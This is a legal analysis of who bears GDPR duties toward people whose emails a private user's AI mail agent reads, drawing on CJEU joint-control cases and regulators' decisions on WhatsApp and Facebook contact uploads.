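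## Who is responsible: the user, the provider or both

If Ana's use of her agent is exempt, what Ben can demand under the GDPR depends on her provider's role. The provider may be a controller in its own right, a joint controller with Ana, or her processor.

If the provider is a controller, it owes Ben all the duties that the exemption spares Ana, so he can ask the company directly for a copy of his data, or to correct or delete it.

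Joint controllers decide together why and how to process data. Article 26 lets them divide their duties, but Ben could exercise his rights against either, whatever they had agreed. Under Article 82, each is in principle liable for all of any damage and can then recover the other's share. If Ana is exempt, Ben can pursue only the provider, but he can hold it to all the duties and liability the two would otherwise have shared. The tenant is better off because Ana probably isn't exempt for his emails, so he could pursue both her and the provider.

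If the provider is only Ana's processor, Ben has hardly anyone to turn to.

### A processor for someone outside the law

Suppose Ben learns that Ana's provider stores a chat summarising his depression, and asks the company to delete it. If the provider is a processor, it could reply that the decision is Ana's. Only controllers have to respond to requests for access or erasure; Article 28 requires processors to help them. Ana would be the controller, but the GDPR does not apply to her. If hackers steal the chat, the processor has to tell Ana under Article 33, but Ana does not have to tell Ben.

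The last sentence of recital 18 narrows this gap by keeping the GDPR in force for "controllers or processors" that provide the means for household processing. A processor has its own duties, mainly to keep the data secure and to process it only as instructed. If the provider left its servers unprotected and Ben was harmed as a result, he could claim compensation from it, and a regulator could fine it.

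Ben still lacks his other rights. A recital cannot add duties that the articles do not contain. This one also mentions controllers and processors separately, so the legislators must have expected some companies to serve private individuals without becoming controllers. A company that only stores someone's backup files might be an example.

Ben has a better chance if he can show that Ana's provider does more than carry out her instructions than if he argues that it cannot be a processor. He could make the second argument from Article 4(8), which defines a processor as someone who acts for a controller. If Ana is outside the law, the provider has no controller to act for, so it must be a controller itself. This would close the gap, but it would also make the backup company a controller for files it never looks at and leave the word "processors" in the recital with no purpose.

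### The tests for control

Since *Google Spain*, a 2014 case about search results, the CJEU has read the definition of a controller broadly to give people effective and complete protection. The EDPB takes the same approach in its Guidelines 07/2020 on controllers and processors, which *A Matter of (Joint) control?* (van Mil and Quintais, 2022) summarises. For each processing operation, the EDPB looks at who actually influenced the purposes and essential means, whatever the contract calls the parties. The same company can therefore be a controller for one operation and a processor for another.

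The regulators' earlier opinion, from 2010, treats the choice of which data to process and for how long as part of the essential means, as De Conca (2020) discusses in *Between a rock and a hard place*. Lesser choices do not make a company a controller. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation setting out its early thinking, lists hardware, computing resources and cybersecurity arrangements as examples of what a processor may decide. A provider that sets how long Ben's text is kept is therefore deciding something essential, though it can reply that Ana accepted the period when she signed up and can delete the chat sooner.

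Two cases about Facebook established that a party with little influence over data processing can still be a joint controller. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and produced anonymous statistics for the company. A German regulator ordered the company to deactivate the page. The CJEU held that the company was a joint controller even though it never saw the visitors' personal data. The court reasoned that the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies by creating the page, and had chosen the criteria for the statistics.

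The CJEU said that joint controllers need not be equally responsible. But it also said the company's responsibility appeared "even greater" for visitors who had no Facebook account, as EU Law Analysis (2018) notes. This reasoning would count against Ana if she were not exempt. Her tenant may never have accepted the provider's terms, and the provider has his messages only because she connected her mailbox.

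In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. Chen, Edwards and colleagues, in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?*, explain that the shop had a decisive influence on the collection because it embedded the button, and that both companies gained commercially. Van Mil and Quintais find it artificial to exclude the later use, since the shop wanted the publicity that came from it. The limit does help ordinary users, because without it, connecting a mailbox could make Ana responsible for everything her provider went on to do with the tenant's emails.

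In the latest case, *Russmedia*, the company running a Romanian marketplace site said it merely provided a service. In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A court awarded her €7,000, but a second court overturned the award because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement. She appealed again, and the judges referred the case to the CJEU.

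In *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (2025), the CJEU held that the advertiser mainly decided the purposes and means of the processing, but that Russmedia was a controller too. A company is a controller only if it influences the processing for its own purposes, for example by publishing personal data for commercial or advertising purposes that go beyond providing a service to the user. Russmedia's terms allowed it to use, modify and distribute whatever people posted, and to pass it to partners. The CJEU also counted decisions about the audience, presentation and duration of advertisements as decisions about the essential means. It was no defence that Russmedia had not written the advertisement or known that it was false.

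Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, says it is unclear how much the ruling depended on Russmedia's very broad terms, and suggests that a platform with narrower rights might not be a joint controller. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, reads the CJEU's reasons as alternatives, any of which might be enough. A critic writing on Verfassungsblog (2025) calls the clause in the terms "probably innocuous" and objects that the EDPB's guidelines give facts priority over contracts. That priority is a good reason not to rely on the terms alone, though a court can fairly take them into account when a company reserves the right to exploit people's data.

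*Russmedia* is too recent to bind British courts, as Woods points out, so a British judge could apply the two Facebook cases without following it.

Like Russmedia, Ana's provider did not write the messages but decides how its system handles them. But it does not publish them, and the harm in *Russmedia* came from publication. The ruling's distinction between providing a service to the user and pursuing the company's own purposes is more useful for agents, because most agent providers do both.

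### Ana's agent, one operation at a time

In its Guidelines 02/2021 on voice assistants, the EDPB considered four common purposes separately: carrying out requests, improving the system, identifying people by voice and profiling them. A mail agent's operations also need to be considered separately, because Ana has much more influence over some than over others.

If Ana asks her agent when Ben can come to dinner, she decides the purpose of the search and the provider's software carries it out. The provider has its best case for being a processor here, because it is acting on her request. But a processor is supposed to work on the controller's documented instructions, and Ana cannot instruct a large AI company to do anything that its product does not already offer. The ICO expects a developer that puts its own model into a consumer product, such as a chatbot, to be a controller for much of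 the processing. Google already behaves like a controller when it names legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing data about other people, because a processor relies on its controller's basis.

The provider is therefore probably a controller for answering Ana's requests, perhaps jointly with her. This is the least certain of the role assignments. A provider that used Ben's text only to answer her, and deleted it immediately afterwards, would have a good argument that it was just a processor.

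Responsibility for an agent's memory depends on who decides what it should remember. If Ana tells the agent to note that Ben is allergic to nuts, she has chosen the fact and the reason for keeping it. If the product scans her chats and saves whatever seems useful, the provider has chosen what kinds of facts to save and how later answers will use them. The provider is then a controller for a saved note that Ben suffers from depression, for example. Ana may be a joint controller, because she switched the feature on and benefits from it, much as the education company benefited from Facebook's statistics. If her use is private, Ben can still bring his complaint to the provider alone.

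A provider can do security work as a processor or as a controller. When it checks incoming emails for text designed to mislead the agent, it is protecting the service Ana asked for, and a processor has to take such measures anyway. But if it keeps chats to investigate abuse across all its accounts or to defend itself in court, it has its own reasons for keeping Ben's words, and it may keep them after Ana has deleted the chat. It is the sole controller for that storage.

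The provider is most clearly responsible when it trains on the data, because it decides to train and owns the resulting model. In one of its scenarios, the ICO treats a developer that reuses data from a client's service to train its general model as a separate controller. The ICO says a processor could not do this unless the client agreed to pass on the data for that purpose. The same should apply to human review done to improve the product.

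The shop with the "Like" button is a weak basis for treating Ana as a joint controller for sending the data if she leaves a training setting on. The shop gained publicity from the button, while Ana gains nothing in particular from the training of the next model. Only her tenant would have a reason to try the argument, since the household exemption would probably cover Ben's messages.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when the agent passes data to an outside service. Suppose the agent books a table and gives a restaurant's booking service Ben's name and nut allergy. Van Mil and Quintais considered a similar case, in which someone asks Google Assistant to play a song on Spotify. They tentatively concluded that Google and Spotify were joint controllers for collecting the request and passing it on, because Spotify had deliberately built the connection, and that each was the sole controller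 for its own later use of the data. On this view, the booking service would be responsible to Ben for how it uses his allergy information.

Ben will not know whether his words are in a chat, a memory, a security log or a training set. A company that is a controller for any of these has to respond for that part, and it can find out where his words are much more easily than he can. It should therefore treat a request from him as covering everything it holds.

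### Should the user be a controller at all?

Lawyers debated many of the same questions about smart speakers before mail agents existed. Van Mil and Quintais imagine that Alice owns a Google Home and her room-mate Bob tells it to change the music. They conclude that Alice is, at first sight, a joint controller for the collection and transmission of Bob's request, because she chose the assistant for her own purposes and left it on standby. The household exemption arguably covers her at home, but it probably would not if the assistant on her phone recorded bystanders while she ran errands.

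They think this state of the law is undesirable. Alice cannot explain to Bob what Google does with his voice, and she probably cannot give him a copy of all his data. They prefer the legal scholar Michèle Finck's test, under which a person who merely chooses a service and enables someone else's processing is not a controller. This test would protect Alice even where the household exemption does not.

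De Conca reaches a similar result by looking at the owner's position. She accepts that a broad reading could make the owner of a smart speaker a controller, because the owner buys it, switches it on and does not mute it when guests arrive. But she argues that the owner has no power to negotiate with Amazon or Google and does not need the guests' voices to play a song. Guests also have ordinary civil claims if the device harms them. By comparison, a guest injured by a faulty household appliance could not hold the host liable under product liability law merely for having bought it. She also cites Advocate General Bobek's warning in *Fashion ID*: "Making everyone responsible means that no-one will in fact be responsible."

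These arguments help Ana less than they help the owner of a speaker. A speaker picks up a guest's conversation by accident, whereas Ana's agent reads Ben's emails because she wants to know what is in them. She also chooses the account and writes the requests, so she looks more like a controller than Alice does. But the exemption covers her more securely, because the legislators gave correspondence as an example of a household activity.

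The choice between a wider exemption and a narrower definition of control matters more for the tenant. Finck's test might release Ana from her duties to him too, if a court treated connecting the agent as merely choosing a service. That would go too far, because she uses his data to manage a rental, and it is reasonable to expect a landlord to think before giving a tenant's correspondence to a new company.

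Chen and colleagues objected to the all-or-nothing choice. They studied tools that protect a smart home by keeping and analysing data on the owner's equipment. They observed that the CJEU had widened joint control and had never accepted a claim to the household exemption, so a person who installed such a tool to protect her family's privacy could become legally responsible for the tool's data processing. They feared that this would discourage people from using the tools.

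One proposal for reform would divide responsibility according to four kinds of control. The developers of a system decide how its parts exchange data, manufacturers decide what it collects, app makers decide how to interpret the data, and users decide which functions to turn on. Each group would be responsible for misusing its own kind of control. The provider of an agent usually has the first three kinds. Ana would be responsible for telling the agent to compile a file on Ben's health, and the provider would be responsible for keeping more of Ben's messages than the task required. Each would therefore be responsible for what they can prevent.

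### Chatbots and the Hamburg position

In *Data subjects as controllers*, Moerel and Storm argue that it is unfair to treat chatbot users as controllers for what they type. They rely on a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which said a company may not transfer its responsibility to users, for example through a clause that makes them responsible for their inputs. A company that offers a chatbot to the public should assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data. By this reasoning, Google does not pass its own duties to Ana by telling Gemini users to upload only content they have permission to use.

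The fairness argument is limited because fairness under Article 5 is a duty of controllers. It stops a controller from avoiding its responsibilities but does not by itself turn a processor into a controller. The taskforce was also discussing inputs that become part of a model, so its reasoning applies more directly to training than to a chat that the provider uses only to answer Ana.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection regulator stated in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. It concluded that the organisation that deploys a chatbot, rather than the company that provides the model, should handle people's requests about its inputs and outputs. Moerel and Storm see this position as a threat to people like Ben. They argue that if a chatbot goes directly to consumers and the individual takes the deployer's place, she will often be exempt and the model company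 will be "off the hook", so nobody has to respond to those requests.

This does not necessarily follow. The regulator was writing about deployers, and a company that runs a chatbot for the public both provides and deploys the model. OpenAI operates ChatGPT, stores the chats and sets the rules for them, so it can be responsible for inputs and outputs even on the Hamburg view. The Hamburg position is worse for Ben if his messages have gone into training. If the model contains no personal data, he cannot ask anyone to remove what it learned about him, and can only complain about the chats and the answers.

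The worry is more realistic if Ana downloads a model and runs it herself, because she is then the deployer in the ordinary sense and no company handles the inputs or outputs.

### Agents that users run themselves

A self-hosted agent runs on the user's device, but the model that reads the mail may still run on a company's servers. Where the model runs greatly affects what happens to Ben's messages and whom he can approach. The table assumes Ana is exempt.

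| Set-up | Where the agent sends Ben's message | Who answers to Ben under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model both on Ana's device | Nowhere, unless Ana tells it to | Nobody |
| Agent on Ana's device, model on a company's servers | To the model company, whenever a task needs it | The model company, fully if it is a controller and mainly for security if it is a processor |
| Fully hosted service | To the provider, which may also keep chats and memories | The provider, probably for most operations |

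With a local model, Ana's agent is much like any other program on her computer. No company can train on Ben's messages, review them or keep them after she deletes them. He has no rights against anyone, but he is in nearly the same position as before she installed the agent. The main new risk is that she or the agent will do something careless.

A local agent that calls a remote model can leave Ben in a worse legal position than a hosted service would. Model companies commonly sell this access on business terms, which treat the customer as the controller and the company as a processor. If Ana buys access on such terms, her provider acts only on her behalf under the contract, and she is covered by the household exemption. Ana may have chosen this set-up to protect her friends, since business terms often rule out training on customer data by default. In practice these terms do protect Ben better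 than most consumer terms, but they also give the company a reason to refuse his requests.

Responsibility depends on who actually makes the decisions, so the contract does not settle it. The ICO thinks that when an organisation uses a closed model, joint control is likely to be more common than a controller and processor arrangement, because the customer often cannot understand or influence how the model works. That reasoning applies even more to a private person. The argument for joint control is weaker where the company promptly deletes each request and does nothing else with it, but Ben also has the least to complain about in that case.

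Running the agent at home also makes Ana responsible for its security in practice. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned of the security risks of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. If an agent with access to Ana's mailbox is insecure, a stranger could read everything in the mailbox, including Ben's messages. A hosting company would have a legal duty to guard against this, but the Dutch regulator could not order an exempt user like Ana to secure her agent or fine her for failing to. A public warning is therefore one of the few things it can do for Ben. A firm whose employees connect OpenClaw to their work accounts is a controller, and the regulator could act against it.

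Ben might then try to hold the software's developer responsible. The developer decides what the agent collects, where it stores its memory and whether it asks before sending. The CJEU has held that a controller need not have access to the data, and Chen and colleagues worried that this could make developers of home security tools joint controllers. They also doubted that a volunteer developer could use the household exemption, because the tools serve the user's household, not the developer's.

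An author who only publishes code should not be a controller. Under CJEU case law, a controller must influence the processing for its own purposes, and the author of a free agent has no purpose in reading Ana's mail and may not know that she exists. The ICO accepts that a developer may play no role in the processing if it has only produced an application that others use. Under recital 78 of the GDPR, producers should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account, and Chen and colleagues note that this wording implies that producers are not always controllers.

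If the agent sends its author crash reports that include pieces of Ben's emails, the author is likely to become a controller for those reports. The same applies if the author runs a server that passes messages between the agent and Ana's phone, and he keeps copies for his own use. The ICO also says that releasing a model that contains personal data is itself processing, so it has to be lawful and fair.

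Product law adds few duties for volunteer developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, makes a similar exception. The author of a free agent therefore owes Ben very little, even if a careless default setting exposes his messages. A company that sells the same code as a product cannot rely on these exceptions, and if it also runs the agent on its own servers, it becomes a provider like any other.

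## Uploaded address books as a precedent

The decided cases closest to Ana's involve apps that copy a user's phone contacts. Someone who lets a messaging app read their address book gives the company the phone numbers of people who may never have heard of it. Since 2013, regulators and courts in several countries have had to decide who is responsible for those people's data, and whether a user can agree to the upload on their behalf.

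### What happens in an upload

The Dutch and Canadian regulators jointly investigated WhatsApp in 2012 and published separate reports in January 2013. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority (2013), at the start of the investigation nobody could use the app without giving it their whole address book. WhatsApp treated installing the app on an Android phone as permission. On an iPhone it asked for permission, but a user who refused soon saw a second screen whose only button was "Allow".

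The app then sent every mobile number in the phone book to WhatsApp's servers, and repeated this up to twice a day, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the personal information handling practices of WhatsApp Inc* (2013). The office confirmed with its own tests that the app did not send names or email addresses.

The servers separated the numbers of WhatsApp users from the rest. WhatsApp stored its users' numbers in readable form and kept the others permanently in hashed form, in case their owners joined later. When someone did join, WhatsApp automatically added them to the list of every user who already had their number. If Ana had installed the app then, WhatsApp would have kept a record of Ben's number even if he never used it.

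Hashing puts a number through a formula that produces a fixed-length code. Nobody can run the formula backwards, so WhatsApp argued that the stored codes were anonymous. But there are so few phone numbers that anyone who knows the formula can put every possible number through it and see which one produces a given code. The Canadian office's technicians did this in under three minutes on a low-power desktop computer, once they knew the fixed value that WhatsApp mixed into each number.

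WhatsApp replied that some numbers would share a code, which would hide their owners. But each code had 53 bits, enough for about 9 quadrillion values, while ten digits allow at most 10 billion phone numbers. If the formula spreads the numbers evenly, only about one in a million shares its code with another. Both regulators concluded that the codes were not anonymous.

### Whether a user can consent for a contact

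The Dutch Data Protection Authority held that WhatsApp was the controller. A phone number is information about the person who has it, so only that person or a legal representative can consent to its use. Users could not consent for the people in their address books unless those people had authorised them. WhatsApp relied on no other legal basis, so it broke Dutch law each time it processed a non-user's number.

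The regulator also found the collection excessive, because somebody who wants to message one or two friends doesn't need to hand over everyone's number and should be able to choose which contacts to share. During the investigation, WhatsApp began to let people with the newest iPhone software refuse access and type in numbers by hand, which ended this breach for them. Other users had no such choice, so Jacob Kohnstamm, the regulator's chairman, was still "not completely satisfied", according to a joint statement published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013).

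Requiring every contact's consent creates a practical problem, because an app cannot tell which contacts have consented until it has looked at their numbers. The Dutch regulator's solution, "compare and forget", let WhatsApp rely on its legitimate interests to read the whole address book briefly and find the contacts who already used the app. WhatsApp could not use non-users' numbers for anything else and had to delete them immediately afterwards. WhatsApp said hashing already achieved this, but the regulator disagreed because the company kept the hashes and could work out the numbers from them.

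The Canadian office, applying a different law, accepted that WhatsApp could collect non-users' numbers with the user's consent, but not that it could keep them after identifying them as non-users'. The two regulators therefore disagreed about whether Ana can consent on Ben's behalf, but both would have let WhatsApp check his number and then required the company to delete it.

Neither regulator fined WhatsApp or criticised its users, and the Dutch regulator did not discuss the household exemption. WhatsApp later lost a related case in the Netherlands over its failure to appoint a Dutch representative. LexBlog's *The Hague District Court's WhatsApp Decision Creates Concerns for Mobile App Developers* (2017) reports that the court ruled in November 2016 that Dutch privacy law applied to the company because it offered its app on phones in the country. Simmons & Simmons' *No processing without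 representation* reports that WhatsApp faced penalties of €10,000 a day, up to €1 million, if it still did not appoint a representative.

### Invitations in the user's name

Facebook went further than WhatsApp by sending the invitations itself. In 2010, its Friend Finder let new members import their email contacts and then emailed those who were not on Facebook. vzbv, a federation of German consumer organisations, sued under unfair competition law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in its favour in January 2016.

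Facebook's users had started the process, but the Federal Court of Justice treated the emails as Facebook's own advertising. It found that Facebook's commercial interest in them outweighed the users' private one, according to Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* (2016). The emails were unlawful harassment because the recipients had not expressly agreed to receive advertising. According to a summary by vzbv (2014), the appeal court in Berlin had held that naming the user as the sender made no difference. That court had also found a breach of data protection law.

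The Federal Court of Justice found that Facebook had misled the users. The registration screen asked "Are your friends already on Facebook?" but did not explain that Facebook would analyse the imported contacts and write to people outside the network. More detailed information elsewhere on the site was not enough, because not every user would see it. The court upheld an order against the practice. By then Facebook had changed the practice to let new users decide who received an invitation, according to SKW Schwarz's *"Are your friends already on Facebook?" violates competition law*.

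### The mother in Bad Hersfeld

In May 2017, a lower German court put the responsibility on the user. The family court in Bad Hersfeld ordered the mother of an 11-year-old boy who had WhatsApp on his phone to get consent forms from everyone in his address book or delete the app. She also had to keep checking that all his contacts had agreed (Jacobs and Schläfer, 2017, *Use of WhatsApp violating data privacy laws*).

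klicksafe's *WhatsApp*, a page from a German internet safety service, quotes the court's summary of its ruling. Anyone who lets WhatsApp continuously transfer contacts' data without first asking them is "committing a tortious act", a civil wrong for which the contacts could send a formal warning at the user's expense. The court based this on the contacts' right to control information about themselves, and thought they might also claim damages.

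Jacobs and Schläfer, writing for the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, criticised the court for overlooking WhatsApp, which they considered solely responsible for processing the contacts. WhatsApp's terms required users to confirm that they were authorised to provide the numbers. The court did not consider whether this clause was valid, although German law invalidates standard terms that are surprising and unfairly disadvantage the customer.

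The objection is strong, but it doesn't fully answer the ruling. WhatsApp's responsibility for its servers does not settle whether a user wrongs her friends by giving the company their numbers. The better criticism is that the ruling is disproportionate. WhatsApp had millions of users in the Netherlands alone by 2013, and under the ruling almost all of them would have been committing a civil wrong every day by using an ordinary app as designed. If the same rule applied to agents, Ana would need 1,200 consent forms. The ruling came from a court of first instance, in a family case rather than a claim by one of the contacts, and other courts do not have to follow it.

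### The decisions under the GDPR

Belgium's regulator returned to the question of consent in May 2020, when it fined the company behind the social network Twoo €50,000. Twoo let members invite people from their address books and had ticked the contacts' names in advance. The regulator held that members could not consent on behalf of the people they invited, and again distinguished unlawful invitations from a brief check for contacts who were already members.

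The largest case is again about WhatsApp. In December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a general investigation into whether the company told people enough about what it did with their data. WhatsApp now used "lossy" hashing, which discards part of the information so that several phone numbers can share one code. According to the law firm Erdem & Erdem, the Commission accepted in its draft decision that a non-user's number was no longer personal data after this hashing.

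Other national regulators disagreed with parts of the draft, and in 2021 the EDPB settled the dispute with a binding decision. It did not object in principle to matching an address book against a list of users. But WhatsApp stored the codes in a table with the phone numbers of the users who had uploaded them, and the EDPB held that this table was personal data. The table therefore needed its own legal basis, and WhatsApp had to inform the non-users, according to TrustArc's *Lessons from EDPB Binding Decision*. The link to the uploader narrows down whose number a code represents. A code that could belong to any of several strangers points to Ben if WhatsApp knows it came from Ana's phone.

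WhatsApp also argued that it handled non-users' numbers only as a processor, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. If that were right, many non-users would have had nobody to complain to, because the household exemption would have covered the users. The Data Protection Commission's *WhatsApp Ireland Ltd August 2021* (2021) treats this argument as a separate question. The Commission's final decision found that WhatsApp had breached Article 14 of the GDPR by not telling non-users that it processed their data, according to Mondaq's *Transparency matters*. Only controllers have a duty to inform people under Article 14, so the Commission had rejected WhatsApp's argument.

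The Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million, mostly for other failings, including poor explanations to its own users of how it shared data with other Facebook companies. The sum therefore does not show how seriously regulators take uploaded contacts.

WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's decision in the EU courts. The General Court refused to hear the case in December 2022 because it thought WhatsApp could contest only the Irish decision, in a national court. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that order on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back for a ruling on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR at all, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). The EDPB's view of the stored codes could therefore still be overturned.

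Italy's regulator fined the American company behind Clubhouse, an audio chat app, €2 million in 2022. Among other things, it criticised the company for telling people too little about how it used data on its users and their "friends", and for letting users store and share recordings without the speakers' consent. Like the Irish fine, this one covered several failings, so it doesn't show how large a fine for uploading contacts alone would be.

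### Were the users exempt?

In all the regulators' cases, the company was held responsible for what it did with the contacts, and no user received a fine or an order. This is consistent with users being exempt, but it doesn't establish that they are. The Dutch regulator found WhatsApp to be the controller without considering whether its users might be joint controllers. Regulators also have little reason to pursue users when one order to the company changes the app on every phone.

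There is still a good argument that the users were exempt, since the legislators and the CJEU both treat keeping an address book as a private activity. Uploading it goes further, but a user who wants to find her friends on an app is acting for private reasons. The Bad Hersfeld ruling does not directly contradict this, because the court relied on tort law, and an exemption from the GDPR would not by itself protect Ana from a tort claim.

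### What carries over to agents

Ana's approval of the permission screen does not count as Ben's consent, just as a WhatsApp user's permission does not count as consent from their contacts. The company may ask her to promise that she has permission to share his messages, as Google does, which resembles the clause in WhatsApp's terms. But Ben has not agreed to the company's terms, so her promise cannot take away his rights against it.

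The Dutch regulator's criticism of all-or-nothing access also applies, because Ana may not be able to exclude messages from her sister or her doctor when she connects her mailbox. The criticism is stronger against an index of the whole mailbox than against live search. A setting to exclude chosen senders would help in both cases, and it would be a small change compared with the one WhatsApp made for iPhone users.

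The EDPB's reasoning about the table of codes suggests that providers may not be able to avoid the GDPR by removing names. If a provider stores a note under Ana's account that says only that "a close friend" has started treatment for depression, Ana and anyone who knows her may easily work out that the friend is Ben. Disconnecting the note from Ana's account would protect Ben more than deleting his name.

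### Where the comparison fails

The clearest difference is that WhatsApp received phone numbers without names, while the company running an agent receives what Ben wrote about his illness. The user's reasons for sharing may be equally innocent, but the possible harm to the contact is much greater. The Dutch solution is also harder to use, because Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't let a company process health data on the basis of legitimate interests alone. The company also needs one of a short list of further justifications, such as the person's explicit consent.

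On the other hand, an agent usually has a better reason than WhatsApp did to read other people's data. WhatsApp did not need Ben's number to connect Ana with friends who already used the app, and it uploaded her phone book every day whether or not she was looking for anyone. Her agent does need Ben's email to find out when he is free, and reads it because she has asked. WhatsApp argued unsuccessfully that it was only working for its users. That argument is more plausible for an agent that answers a single question, but it is weaker if Ana has instead set up a task that reads each message as it arrives.

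Another part of the Dutch reasoning may not apply to agents. Dutch telecoms law, which implements EU rules, requires a company to get the user's consent before reading data stored on her device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service she has requested. The regulator inferred that if the data are about other people, the only possible legal basis for using them is in principle those people's consent. The inference is doubtful, since the rule exists to protect the owner of the phone. In any case, Ana's agent reads her mail on Google's servers, and at her request. The agent's provider therefore has more room to rely on legitimate interests than WhatsApp had in 2013, at least for messages that contain nothing sensitive.

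Address books helped WhatsApp and Facebook recruit new users, and the German court stressed that commercial interest when it called Facebook's invitations advertising. An agent provider, by contrast, gains nothing directly when Ana learns that Ben is free on Friday, and a reply the agent sends for her is a private message. If the provider added a line inviting Ben to try the product, that line would look much more like Facebook's emails, even though the message came from Ana's address.

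WhatsApp also built a directory by combining its users' phone books into a lasting record of people outside the service, which it used when one of them joined. An agent that searches live mail doesn't need such a record, and its memory of Ben normally belongs to Ana's account alone. A provider would come much closer to the older cases if it linked what several users' mailboxes contained about him. Stored contact data can also leak. In 2013 Facebook reported a breach that had disclosed contact details uploaded through its contact importer, and in 2018 it agreed to stop using non-users' information from address books, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Facebook agrees to stop using non-users' personal information in users' address books* (2018).

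An agent may keep other people's data even without a directory. Under the Dutch rule, WhatsApp had to delete a non-user's number as soon as it had checked it, while the main consumer agents leave what they retrieved in the chat until the user deletes it or a set period ends. Their providers can reply that a chat is Ana's own record, which she may want to reread, whereas WhatsApp's codes were useful mainly to WhatsApp. That is a fair defence of keeping the answer that Ben is free on Friday, but a much weaker one of keeping the full text of the emails the agent read to find that out, because Ana still has them in her mailbox. A provider could apply "compare and forget" to agents by deleting the retrieved text once the agent has answered.

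## What providers owe to correspondents

A provider that sets how long to keep Ben's messages, or saves notes about him, is a controller for that part of the processing. It needs a legal basis for using his words, and it must tell him what it is doing and respond if he asks for a copy or for deletion. Companies can do this fairly easily for customers, who have accounts and have seen a privacy notice, but it is harder for Ben, who has no account and hasn't seen a notice.

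### Why Ana cannot supply the legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Consumer companies mostly use consent, contract and legitimate interests. The provider has a contract with Ana, but Article 6(1)(b) covers only processing necessary for a contract with the person the data are about. Ben has no contract with the provider, and Ana can't consent for him.

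A contract does not justify everything a provider does even with Ana's own words. Italy's regulator found that OpenAI could not rely on its contract with ChatGPT users to train models on what they typed, according to CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026). A court in Rome annulled the regulator's €15 million fine in March 2026. CERRE is a think tank, and it prepared the report with support or input from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others.

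The provider could ask Ben for consent. In July 2026 the EU's data protection regulators considered a similar problem in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which covers companies that copy web pages in bulk to train AI models. They thought consent would "most probably" not work, because such companies have no direct relationship with the people concerned and cannot reach each of them beforehand. Ana's provider could reach Ben more easily, since his address is on his emails. But it would have to go through her mailbox to find out whom to ask, and 1,200 requests for consent would look much like the invitations that German courts stopped Facebook from sending.

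That leaves legitimate interests, which requires that the company has a lawful interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The EDPB adds that the interest must be clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and that processing is not necessary if an equally effective method would intrude less. If people's rights outweigh the interest, the company can add safeguards to reduce the harm, but the EDPB does not count measures the law already requires.

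Article 6(1)(f) lets the provider rely on the interests of a "third party" as well as its own. The GDPR defines a third party as anyone other than the person concerned, the controller, its processor and the people working under them. Ana is a third party for Ben's data unless she is a joint controller, so her wish to see a friend counts in the provider's favour.

### Answering Ana's question

When Ana asks her agent when Ben can come to dinner, the provider can easily show a legitimate interest. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users may be a legitimate interest, and CERRE notes that the CJEU ruled in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify. Ana's own interest would be even easier to explain to Ben.

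Necessity limits how much the agent may read. It has to open some of Ben's emails to find the answer, but it can start with this month's and stop when it finds a free evening. Retrieving ten years of his messages would not give Ana a better answer. An index of everyone's mail is hard to justify if live search works as well, though a provider could defend one if live search often missed the right message.

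The balance depends largely on what Ben could reasonably expect. He expects Ana to read his emails, he knows that mail programs search them, and he may know that many people now use AI agents. The EDPB warns against concluding too much from such general awareness. People may realise that others reuse what they put online without expecting it for every purpose or kind of data. The EDPB treats a post with restricted access as less public than an open blog, and an email to one friend is more restricted than either.

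On the other hand, the agent is giving Ben's words back to the person he sent them to. If the text goes no further and the provider soon deletes its copy, the harm to him is slight, and the provider should pass the test. The provider's case is weaker if its staff may read the chat or if it keeps the retrieved emails for months.

CERRE would judge expectations less by what individuals anticipate and more by the EU's AI Act, so that complying with the Act would help a developer in the balancing test. This would give companies a clearer benchmark, but it helps little with a mailbox, because Ben could learn from the Act what a lawful AI system looks like and still not know that his friend has connected one to her mail.

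Some correspondents are children. Article 6(1)(f) gives their interests particular weight, but a provider often cannot tell that an email came from Ana's 12-year-old nephew. Providers would be safer choosing settings that would be acceptable if a child had written any of the messages.

### Remembering Ben

Suppose the agent saves a note that Ben has depression, for use in later chats. The provider wants a more personal assistant, and Ana may want one too. But the note is hard to justify as necessary, because Ben's email is still in the mailbox and the agent can look it up when it matters.

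The provider could reply that an agent without memory will make tactless mistakes, such as proposing a pub crawl for a friend who has told Ana he no longer drinks. Ben benefits if the agent avoids them. But this better justifies saving a note when Ana asks for one than a feature that collects whatever looks useful about everyone she knows.

CERRE lists personalisation among the cases where developers' interests tend to align with those of the people whose data they use. That is plausible for Ana, the user, who gets a better assistant. But Ben, who writes to her, supplies some of the data and gets little in return, so the argument does not extend to correspondents.

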